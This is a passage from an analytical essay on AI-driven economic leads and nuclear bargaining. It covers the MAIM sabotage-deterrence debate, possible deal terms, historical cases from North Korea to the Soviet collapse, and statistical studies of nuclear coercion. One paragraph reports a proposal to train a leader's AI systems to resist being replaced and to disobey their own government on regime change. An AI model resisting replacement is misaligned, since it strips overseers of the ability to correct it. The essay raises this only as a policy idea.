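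Critics doubt that the threat would deter a determined leader. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which stops its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the leader towards less alarming methods, and that protecting its projects would divert resources from research. Their reply shows that threats could slow the leader down, which is a weaker effect than the words "mutual assured" suggest.

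Rivals would also have to know how far each other's projects had advanced. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than the proposal suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to mistaken attacks, but say that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem. They are probably right, but a policy that gives governments plans for sabotage also gives them more ways to act on bad information.

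The leader could respond by making its data centres much harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if cyberattacks and covert methods stopped working, only missile strikes would be left, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and in such a war, bombing a data centre might seem a modest step. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

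A LessWrong essay, *The Jackpot Jinx*, argues that MAIM fails because the prize for winning is effectively infinite, so racing always beats cooperating. This argument is too broad, since no threat could deter a government that put an infinite value on winning. The prize is also smaller if the loser still has a working nuclear deterrent.

That deterrent is also a problem for MAIM's supporters, who assume that the winner of the AI race could dominate a nuclear-armed loser. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects that assumption and concludes that the fear of a rival winning the race does not justify pre-emptive attacks. If Fearon is right, the lagging state does not need to sabotage its rival to survive.

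A lagging state might still want to use the threat of sabotage in bargaining. If a leader growing at 30 per cent a year lost six months of growth, its output would be about 12 per cent lower at every later date than without the delay, as long as growth continued at that rate. The leader should therefore be willing to give up as much as 12 per cent of its later output to avoid the delay, compared with 1 per cent to avoid a 1 per cent risk of ruin. In practice, sabotage would rarely stop growth completely, and the leader would retaliate. But a laggard that could reliably cause delays would have a more useful bargaining tool than its missiles, which it could keep to deter the leader from invading in response.

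### What a deal could contain

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rivals able to disable each other's projects would eventually negotiate over how to share the benefits of AI. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make attacking less attractive than leaving things as they are. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* combines MAIM with earlier plans for international control of AI. The table below lists four terms that a deal might include and each side's main reasons for accepting or refusing them.

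| Term | Why the leader might accept | Why it might refuse | Why the laggard might accept | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared access to AI | The laggard has less reason for sabotage | The laggard could design better weapons | Its own economy grows faster | The leader could cut off access |
| Yearly payments | They cost little once growth is fast | They may invite new demands | It gains income it could not earn alone | It becomes dependent on its rival |
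| Guarantee of sovereignty | Conquest is worth little to a fast-growing country | It loses a threat it could use in other disputes | It protects what it values most | A stronger leader could break its word |
| Limits on missile defence and submarine tracking | The laggard has less reason to strike early | Its own cities stay exposed | Its deterrent keeps working | Inspections might reveal where its weapons are |

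Payments would be easier to sustain if they grew with the leader's economy. A leader that paid half a per cent of its output would pay 4.5 units in the first year and about 62 in year ten, when the laggard's own output would be 134. That payment would raise the laggard's income by almost half, giving it that much more to lose in a war. The leader could still stop paying at any time, but the laggard's threats might then be more believable because it would be defending an agreed payment rather than demanding a new one.

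The laggard should prefer gains that the leader can't take back. Power stations and robot factories on its own soil would keep working after a quarrel, unlike AI services running on American servers. Fearon describes a precedent from classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory might let its rivals make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack it.

The leader would worry about handing over exactly the assets that the laggard wanted most. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected the Soviet Union to use them to press for more. The leader would have the same fear about chips and AI models that could improve the laggard's weapons. Fearon finds that war over such transfers becomes possible only if even the smallest one sharply changes the military odds, so it helps to transfer assets gradually. The leader can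 deliver computing power in small batches and stop if the laggard misuses it, but a single copy of a powerful AI model would give the laggard the whole model at once.

The leader gives up little by guaranteeing the laggard's sovereignty, so the guarantee is easy to offer, but the laggard may not believe it. Delaney raises the possibility of training the leader's AI systems to refuse to help topple a foreign government, and to resist any attempt to replace them with systems that would help. The laggard would need some way to inspect the training, and the leader would have to accept AI systems that could disobey its own government. Few governments seem likely to agree to that.

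Limits on defences address the laggard's fear more directly. Fearon's 1995 model implies that the larger the advantage of striking first, the fewer agreements both sides will keep, so protecting the laggard's second strike makes both sides more likely to keep the other terms. Such limits may also be easier to check than limits on AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive monitoring. Interceptor bases and large fields of underwater sensors would be easier to spot.

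The main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for limiting how well states protect their AI projects against sabotage. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's development of weapons that missile defences cannot stop, such as the Poseidon nuclear torpedo. A leader growing at 30 per cent a year could build defences much faster after leaving such a treaty, so the laggard would want a long notice period and weapons like Poseidon already in service.

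Other researchers advise the leader to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, which is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient American AI industry to deter conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances to the other side in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Resilience alone would take away the laggard's ability to threaten delay and give it nothing in return, so the laggard would do best to ask for a share while the leader's data centres were still easy to disable.

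## Historical cases of rich states facing poorer nuclear rivals

Rich states have faced much poorer nuclear powers before, so history offers a rough check on these bargaining models. The United States and its allies face two such rivals today, North Korea and Russia. Two older cases are related but less direct. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows what one leader did when nobody could retaliate in kind, and the collapse of the Soviet Union shows that a nuclear arsenal may not keep a state from breaking up.

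### North Korea

No nuclear state is poorer relative to its opponents than North Korea. South Korea's central bank estimates the North's 2025 national income at $33.8 billion, or 1.8 per cent of the South's (The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea and the United States, whose economy is roughly $30 trillion, together produce about 950 times as much as the North. The estimate for the North is unreliable, and 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) warns that the central bank's method can mislead. But even if the North's true income were three times as high, the ratio would still be above 300.

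The United States has spent more than thirty years trying to end North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to a SIPRI estimate cited in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026). International inspectors have not worked there since 2009. South Korea's president said in January 2026 that the North was producing enough material for up to 20 weapons a year.

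At a 2019 summit in Hanoi, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon, North Korea's best-known nuclear site, in return for relief from the five most damaging of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions. President Trump walked out, saying that this amounted to lifting all the sanctions and that the North had other nuclear sites. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026) reported in August that Trump wanted another meeting, although the previous three had achieved nothing. Kim would probably demand more now than he did in Hanoi. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, expects him to demand recognition as a nuclear power before agreeing to meet, and an end to UN sanctions after that.

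North Korea has not extracted much either. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) describes more than twenty years of stop-start negotiations in which North Korea used its nuclear programme as leverage. North Korea won limited aid and never got a broader political settlement. The Congressional Research Service put American aid to the North between 1995 and 2008 at about $1.3 billion, most of it food and fuel. That is less than 0.001 per cent of American GDP over those years.

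Acton and Panda conclude that nuclear weapons probably confer political power, but that the effect is weak and mostly benefits otherwise weak states. China's first nuclear weapons, in the 1960s, gave Washington a reason to improve relations with China, then poor and isolated, although Washington's main motive was to balance against the Soviet Union. China's influence today rests on its economy, diplomacy and conventional forces.

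A bigger arsenal may not help North Korea much. The East-West Center's *Why North Korean Nuclear Blackmail is Unlikely* (2023) argues that even an expanded force is unlikely to embolden it to demand specific concessions from Seoul or use conventional attacks more aggressively. Recently, North Korea seems to have earned more from arms sales than from nuclear threats. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* attributes the country's economic recovery to income from those sales and that trade.

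This record should discourage a country that has fallen behind and hopes to claim a share of the leader's growth. The comparison is loose, though, because North Korea mostly offered to halt its programme in return for payment. It rarely, if ever, threatened Washington with nuclear war unless it paid, so nobody knows how much that threat would yield.

Nuclear weapons also don't fully explain why nobody has invaded North Korea. The armistice that ended the Korean War had already held for 53 years when the North first tested one in 2006. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It held back partly because former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang opened the way to a deal, and partly because American commanders expected a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and China had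 already sent an army to save the North in 1950.

Chinese support still makes an attack on North Korea more dangerous, even if China dislikes Kim's arsenal. Feng describes Kim's trip to Beijing in early December 2026 as the first official state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982, and notes that official summaries of the last three meetings between Kim and Xi Jinping leave out denuclearisation. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Feng, thinks China is privately uneasy because the arsenal strengthens American alliances in the region.

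### The contrast with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its economy is roughly ten times the size of North Korea's. If relative wealth alone decided which country the United States attacked, North Korea would have been the more likely target.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributes the difference to intentions. By Croucher's account, Rubio said that the war was meant to stop Iran from ever developing a nuclear weapon, and that Kim is not an expansionist and only wants his regime to survive. Rubio was once among the Senate's fiercest critics of Pyongyang, and his milder view of Kim may be a response to Kim's 60 warheads.

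Even so, Iran and North Korea differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the bomb. Iran could fire missiles at Israel and the Gulf states, but it had no capital of a U.S. ally within artillery range and no great power committed to fighting for it. The United States also did not attack North Korea in 1994, when North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

The contrast suggests that a weaker state is in most danger when its rival fears its future arsenal but is not yet deterred by its current one. A growth lead could bring back that danger. If the leader's new sensors and interceptors made an old arsenal unreliable, the weaker state's position would become less like North Korea's and more like Iran's.

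### Russia and the war in Ukraine

At market exchange rates, the United States and its European allies produce more than twenty times as much as Russia. The ratio is nearer ten after adjusting for lower prices in Russia, which matters because Russia makes most of its own weapons. The United States and its allies wanted Russia to abandon its invasion of Ukraine. They imposed heavy sanctions and armed the Ukrainians, but avoided fighting Russia themselves.

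*Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) reviews official statements by Russia, Ukraine and Western governments from February 2022 to January 2025 to see which steps Russian threats might have prevented. The table lists the main steps.

| Step | What Western governments did |
|---|---|
| Openly sending NATO soldiers to fight in Ukraine | Refused |
| Enforcing a no-fly zone over Ukraine | Refused |
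| Letting aircraft attack Russian forces from NATO airfields | Refused |
| German Taurus cruise missiles | Refused under Chancellor Scholz |
| British Storm Shadow cruise missiles | Supplied from May 2023 |
| American-made F-16 fighters | Agreed in June 2023, after long hesitation in Washington |
| Longer-range American ATACMS missiles against Crimea | Allowed in early 2024 |
| Donated weapons in Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region of Russia | Accepted in August 2024 |
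| ATACMS missiles against targets deeper inside Russia | Allowed in late 2024 |

Russian threats seem to have worked best at preventing direct combat between Russian and NATO forces. Both sides wanted to avoid that, and Russia stayed away from NATO territory. The threats did much less to stop the supply of weapons to Ukraine, though they may have delayed it. President Biden ruled out sending rockets that could reach Russia in May 2022, and Ukraine waited another two and a half years for permission to fire ATACMS missiles deep into Russia. Nuclear fear cannot account for the whole delay, because American officials told reporters that they also considered whether Ukraine needed a weapon and could use it, and whether the United States had any to spare. Allison thinks Washington was too cautious from early 2023, and that this seriously harmed Ukraine, but also warns that nobody can establish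 what the threats caused without records of the decisions.

Western governments increased their aid to Ukraine in small steps and watched for a Russian reaction after each one. This richer coalition split one large demand on a nuclear power into many small ones, and the tactic mostly worked. A Russian analyst quoted by Allison said the Americans had cut Russia's big red lines into dozens of thin threads and crossed them bit by bit. When the United States finally allowed deeper strikes into Russia, Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, at the city of Dnipro with a conventional warhead, after notifying the United States.

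Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, went further than its supporters. It attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations in May 2024 and destroyed many Russian strategic bombers in June 2025. A literal reading of Russian doctrine could have justified a nuclear response to the radar attacks. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either operation, so its real threshold was evidently higher than its stated one, at least in those cases.

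Threats had become so common by then that it was hard to know which to believe. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, classes most of them as frightening allusions or gestures that came with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. The main exception came in late September and early October 2022, when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson. Public and secret evidence then indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainian advance.

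Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon. The United States had warned of catastrophic consequences if it did, and China and India had made clear they opposed nuclear use. A poorer nuclear state facing the same choice against a much richer AI leader might have fewer powerful partners to offend, and so less reason to hold back.

In early December 2026, Russia was still attacking Kyiv daily with drones and missiles. Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, reports that Russia lost ground in October for the second month running, while Ukraine's count of Russian casualties reached a record 54,400. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November ended without a breakthrough, and Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reports that no date had been set for the next round.

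Russian officials also kept up their warnings. In September, as Britain and France planned a peacekeeping mission, Putin said that European troops in Ukraine would mean war with Russia (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Putin threatens Europe with war if troops deploy to Ukraine*, 2026). In November, former president Dmitry Medvedev claimed that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike (Sanders, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, 2026). A week earlier, Russia, China and the United States had jointly reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Trump's envoy Jared Kushner credited Putin with restraint and said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine (Lemon, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*, 2026).

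Acton and Panda give a mixed account of the political benefits of Russia's nuclear arsenal. It probably made Washington more reluctant to let Ukraine join NATO, and the United States still treats Russia as an equal in arms control, although Senator John McCain called it "a gas station masquerading as a country". But the arsenal did not keep Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence or deter it from trying to recover the territory Russia has annexed.

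The allies have not got what they wanted either. Ukraine has survived as a state, but nearly five years of sanctions and military aid have not made Russia leave. The allies have spent well under one per cent of their combined output each year on aid to Ukraine, so the war provides little evidence of what a side this much richer could achieve with a full effort.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

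In the late 1940s, the United States came as close to a decisive strategic advantage as any country has. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its output was about five times that of the war-damaged Soviet Union in 1945 and still nearly three times as large in 1950.

The United States wanted freely elected governments in Eastern Europe and international control of atomic energy on terms that suited it, but it got neither. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy, Communists took power in one Eastern European country after another, and in June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal.

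One explanation is that the arsenal was much weaker than it looked. According to declassified figures, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could therefore deter an American attack without a bomb by threatening Western Europe, much as North Korea can by threatening Seoul.

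Other explanations concern what Americans were willing to do. The public wanted its soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, too few to occupy the Soviet Union even if bombing had defeated it. President Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands and told advisers that they were not ordinary military weapons. American officials also thought they had more time. The CIA's best guess in the late 1940s was that the first Soviet bomb would appear in 1953.

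The weakness of the arsenal is a convincing explanation up to about 1948. It is less convincing after that, because the United States had roughly 300 bombs by 1950 and more than 1,000 by 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways of delivering them to America. NSC-68, a strategy paper that officials wrote for Truman in 1950, considered attacking first but rejected it because bombing alone probably wouldn't force a surrender and because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It is impossible to say which reason would have prevailed if the two had conflicted.

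A future leader might show the same restraint. But a laggard would be relying on the character of one foreign government, and the leader would have weapons and robots that did not need a willing public to operate them. The United States took four years to go from nine bombs to about 300, and an economy that could double its factories every year could build a usable force much faster.

### The Soviet collapse

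The Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, more than the United States. The CIA estimated Soviet economic output at roughly half of America's, which many economists later considered too high, and the output of America's allies widened the gap. By the end of 1991, the Soviet Union had lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then broken up into fifteen countries, without being invaded.

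The United States had wanted to contain Soviet power and, under President Reagan, to reduce it, but the Soviet collapse went beyond those aims. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush was still warning Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", because Washington feared what might follow if the Soviet Union broke up.

Some evidence supports the popular view that the arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that the Soviet military took 15 to 17 per cent of output in the 1980s, against about 6 per cent in the United States. In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that a new arms race would be beyond the Soviet Union's strength and that the country would lose it. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline, together with the cost of competing with a richer coalition, was the main reason for the Soviet retreat.

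Soviet military spending had been a heavy burden for decades, and the CIA's estimates show no great jump in response to Reagan's build-up, so the timing fits the popular version less well. Several other things went wrong at once. The price of oil, the country's main export, fell by more than half in 1986. Gorbachev's reforms weakened central planning before markets could replace it, and also eased the censorship and fear that had held the system together. Nationalist movements grew in the republics. A failed coup in August 1991 discredited the central government, and that December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters backed independence.

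Economic pressure is probably a better explanation for why Soviet leaders wanted reform than for why reform ended in collapse. North Korea has been far poorer than the Soviet Union was in the 1980s and, by American estimates, spends a fifth or more of its output on its military. Its government has never tried anything like Gorbachev's reforms, and it has survived. If a country with an AI-driven growth lead tried to bankrupt a poorer rival into collapse, the rival's government could survive as North Korea's has.

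The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons were no use against Polish strikers or Lithuanian voters. They may even have made it easier for Moscow to retreat from Eastern Europe, because they deterred invasion and so reduced its need for a buffer of allied states. An AI-driven growth lead might cause similar political losses for a rival whose nuclear arsenal was intact, especially if its citizens could see how much better people lived elsewhere. But Gorbachev chose not to use force in Eastern Europe, and another Soviet leader might have used it.

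### Slow gaps and fast ones

These cases are too few to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from other factors, even with India and Pakistan added. Acton and Panda do not try to settle whether nuclear superiority is worth having, because there have been so few crises in which nuclear use was plausible. Successful deterrence may also leave little evidence. If Russia's warheads kept American leaders from ever seriously considering an invasion, there may be no record of a meeting at which they decided against one.

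The historical cases are also an imperfect guide because an AI-driven gap could open much faster. Around 1970 the two Koreas had roughly similar incomes per person, and the South's is now 28 times the North's, according to the Korea Economic Institute. That gap took more than fifty years to open, but a leader growing at 30 per cent a year would open one of the same size in about fourteen years over a laggard growing at 3 per cent.

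North Korea also had time to build its deterrent. It took twenty years to get from its first nuclear test to about 60 warheads, and in that time the American economy grew by about half. A leading economy growing at 30 per cent a year would have become 190 times as large over the same period.

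## Statistical studies of nuclear coercion

Political scientists have tried to overcome the shortage of cases by pooling every crisis or threat they can find and looking for patterns. Most of these studies test whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way, or whether a larger arsenal helps more. They control for wealth and conventional strength, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of a growth lead.

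### Do nuclear states make better threats?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Their 2017 chapter, *Standoffs*, tests this more fully with a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which at least one state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened force. Because some states made threats jointly, the chapter analyzes 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

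Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and non-nuclear ones 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a regression to adjust for the conventional balance, the stakes, past conflict between the two states and any show of force. The predicted chance of success fell from 41 per cent for a non-nuclear challenger to 29 per cent for a nuclear one, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. They therefore found no evidence that nuclear weapons help challengers, but did not show that they hurt. The result held when they compared the sizes of the arsenals, and when they counted partial compliance, or compliance after a little fighting, as success.

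Most of these threats were made against countries without nuclear weapons, and only seven against nuclear-armed ones. The Soviet Union threatened Britain over Suez in 1956 and China three times (twice in 1969 and once in 1979), the United States threatened the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and 1970, and India threatened Pakistan in 2001. The threats over Suez and Cuba succeeded and the other four failed. With three successes in seven, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 82 per cent. These cases also can't show whether wealth helps, because the challenger had the larger economy every time. The gap was widest in 2001, when India's economy was about seven times the size of Pakistan's.

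Some threats against non-nuclear states involved much wider economic gaps, and many of those failed too. American threats failed to make Panama remove Manuel Noriega in 1989, Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 or Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. The United States then used force in all three cases and quickly defeated the opposing government or army. A country leading in growth would lack that fallback against a nuclear-armed laggard, so its threats would probably be even less effective.

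### Does the larger arsenal win?

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) found that in crises between nuclear states, the state with more warheads was significantly more likely to achieve its goals. The study covers 20 such crises from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset, a standard record of international crises. Each state facing each nuclear opponent counts as one observation, for a total of 52. Kroenig ran a probit regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusting for conventional superiority, the stakes and second-strike capability. Kroenig explains the result with the reasoning behind damage limitation.

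The 52 observations are not all independent, because a single crisis can supply several with closely related outcomes. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, the Soviet Union faced both Britain and the United States. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins et al., reran the analysis and called the result "extremely unrobust", because other reasonable choices about coding and modelling make it disappear. The paper argues that the important factor is an assured second strike rather than a larger arsenal.

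Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, asked how much larger an arsenal has to be before it makes a difference. They tried every possible threshold on ICB crises up to 2010. Sukin reports the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). If one extra warhead counts as superiority, the superior side wins more often, but this advantage disappears if superiority requires a ratio of at least two to one. Where the ratio was at least eighteen to one, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 per cent of the time, and where it was at least fifty to one, the stronger side always failed.

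That "always" probably rests on a handful of crises. If there were five, a stronger side with a 45 per cent chance of success in each would still fail in all five about one time in twenty. The finding is also about warheads rather than economies. Russia has more warheads than the United States but a far smaller economy, so even a very reliable finding about arsenals would not settle what a growth lead can do.

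If Higgins et al. are right, the leader would gain little by building more warheads and much more by making the laggard's warheads vulnerable. Past crises can't test this well because the usual measures of second-strike capability are crude. Fanlo and Sukin count a state as having a second-strike capability if it has missile submarines, mobile missiles or nuclear bombers on continuous airborne alert. A laggard would still meet this definition if the leader could track all its submarines.

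### Why the studies disagree

The ICB data record the Suez crisis as an American victory, because the United States prevented a threatened Soviet intervention in Egypt. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the crisis as a Soviet success, because Britain and France withdrew after a Soviet threat. Downes and Glaser (2024) think in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that Britain and France very likely withdrew for other reasons. All three readings are defensible, and in a sample this small, coding a few cases differently can change the result.

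The table compares the two main designs.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A demand backed by a threat of force | An international crisis |
| Opponents | With or without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons only |
| Observations | 242, of which 49 have a nuclear challenger | 52, from 20 crises |
| What counts as success | The target meets every demand without a fight | The state achieves its goals in the crisis |
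| Result | Nuclear weapons give no visible advantage | The larger arsenal tends to win |

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the observations in the ICB data contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The ICB data count this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Kroenig has defended the dataset as long established and widely accepted. It is both, but the Congo case was still not a contest between two nuclear powers.

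The two results are compatible if a larger arsenal helps a state keep what it has but not take more. A crisis "win" can be successful deterrence, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only compellence. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) accuses supporters of nuclear superiority of conflating deterrence with compellence. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) gives a more general reason for the conflicting results. Because nuclear crises differ in kind, a pooled estimate depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

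Most of the cases in both datasets involved no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser found that a state backed its demand with an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons in 12 per cent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear challenger, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's. Their own list has ten nuclear threats since 1945, and they count three as plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

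### The disputes that never become crises

A dataset of crises leaves out every dispute in which one side gave way quietly before a crisis began. The resulting distortion, called a selection effect, could hide most of what a country gains from a growth lead. The next table uses invented numbers for two challengers, one much richer than its target and one evenly matched.

| | Much richer challenger | Evenly matched challenger |
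|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Target gives way before a crisis | 80 | 20 |
| Disputes that become crises | 20 | 80 |
| Crises the challenger wins | 4 | 40 |
| Success rate in crises | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate in all disputes | 84% | 60% |

The richer challenger got its way more often, but anyone who studied only the crises would conclude that wealth was a handicap, because crises include only the few targets that cared enough to resist. Fanlo and Sukin explain their own result similarly. They argue that a state with a vastly smaller arsenal will usually concede before a crisis starts, unless conceding would threaten its existence, so the weak states that do end up in crises are unusually determined.

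Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states might make threats only over issues on which the target is bound to resist. They found the reverse, with territory or leadership at stake in 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands and 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. Several threats failed even though the target had little to lose by conceding, as when North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968. Nuclear weapons also gave no advantage in a model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works. These checks are useful, but the dataset still does not record what targets conceded before anyone threatened them.

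Downes and Glaser doubt that there are many hidden concessions to nuclear threats, because a target can wait to see whether a threat is made before conceding, and a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be easy to notice. That seems right for nuclear threats, but a growth lead would also give a country influence through trade, technology and aid. A country that is behind might drop a minor maritime claim to keep its access to the leader's AI models, and no crisis dataset would include that.

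Downes and Glaser also distinguish crises that a state enters knowingly from threats that take it by surprise. A state that stays in an escalating crisis has already taken its rival's strength into account, so that strength is a poor guide to who will win. A state taken by surprise has had no chance to do this, so a large advantage in nuclear capability should help the state threatening it. Their main example of surprise is Japan in 1945, which had entered the war years before the atomic bomb existed.

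For a growth lead, this distinction suggests that a slow, visible industrial boom would mostly change which disputes the laggard entered. A leader that suddenly revealed a working missile defence during a crisis might do much better. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed laggard might respond by striking early.

### War and smaller conflicts

Other researchers have tested the stability-instability paradox by comparing pairs of states over many years. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that war is far less likely when both states have nuclear weapons, and that disputes and war are more likely when only one does. Rauchhaus took this as support for the paradox, because nuclear weapons seemed to prevent major war but not smaller conflicts.

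Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found no significant effect on war or low-level conflict when both states have nuclear weapons. The earlier results had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure Bell and Miller attribute to a computational error. They found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state has nuclear weapons, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring them.

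There is too little history to estimate the size of the effect precisely, even if the data had no errors. Suppose that similar pairs of non-nuclear states fight a war once in every 500 years of observation, and that the data include 800 years for nuclear pairs. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect 1.6 wars among the nuclear pairs, with about a one in five chance of seeing none. A single war would therefore change the estimate a great deal. The death toll at Kargil in 1999 was close to the usual threshold for a war, so the result can depend on whether a researcher includes it.

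If a growth lead let the leader neutralize the laggard's arsenal, the two countries would in effect become a pair in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus's results would predict more disputes and more war between them, while Bell and Miller's would predict an increase only in small conflicts. But most of the non-nuclear states in the data never had nuclear weapons. A state that had just lost the use of its arsenal might behave very differently, especially if it still had thousands of warheads and wasn't sure they were useless.

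Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, re-examined Bell and Miller's result for pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. That result depends on including every possible pair of states and pooling them, which means comparing, say, the United States and Iraq with Bolivia and Nepal as if the bomb were the main remaining difference. Suh found that the emboldening effect is much less robust once the analysis allows for other differences between pairs.

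Atwell and Logan (2026) suggest in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, such as proxy wars. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This is probably the most relevant of these findings for a growth lead, because a richer country can afford to arm more proxies.

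### A hundredfold gap

These models adjust for conventional power, but usually with an index from the Correlates of War project that combines military spending, troops, steel production, energy use and population. The Soviet Union ranked above the United States on that index for much of the 1970s and 1980s, though its economy was perhaps half the size, so the index is a poor proxy for economic growth. Even with a better index, it would be hard to separate the effects of wealth, warheads and resolve using only 20 crises.

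Extending a pattern from past crises to a much larger economic gap requires an assumption about how the success rate changes as the gap grows. Suppose that challengers succeed 30 per cent of the time when the two economies are equal and 40 per cent when the challenger's is ten times as large. If each tenfold increase in the ratio has the same effect on the odds, a hundredfold lead gives a success rate of 51 per cent. If instead each increase of one in the ratio (from two to three, or from 50 to 51) has the same effect on the odds, the success rate is 98 per cent. Both curves fit the two known points exactly, so choosing between them is a guess.

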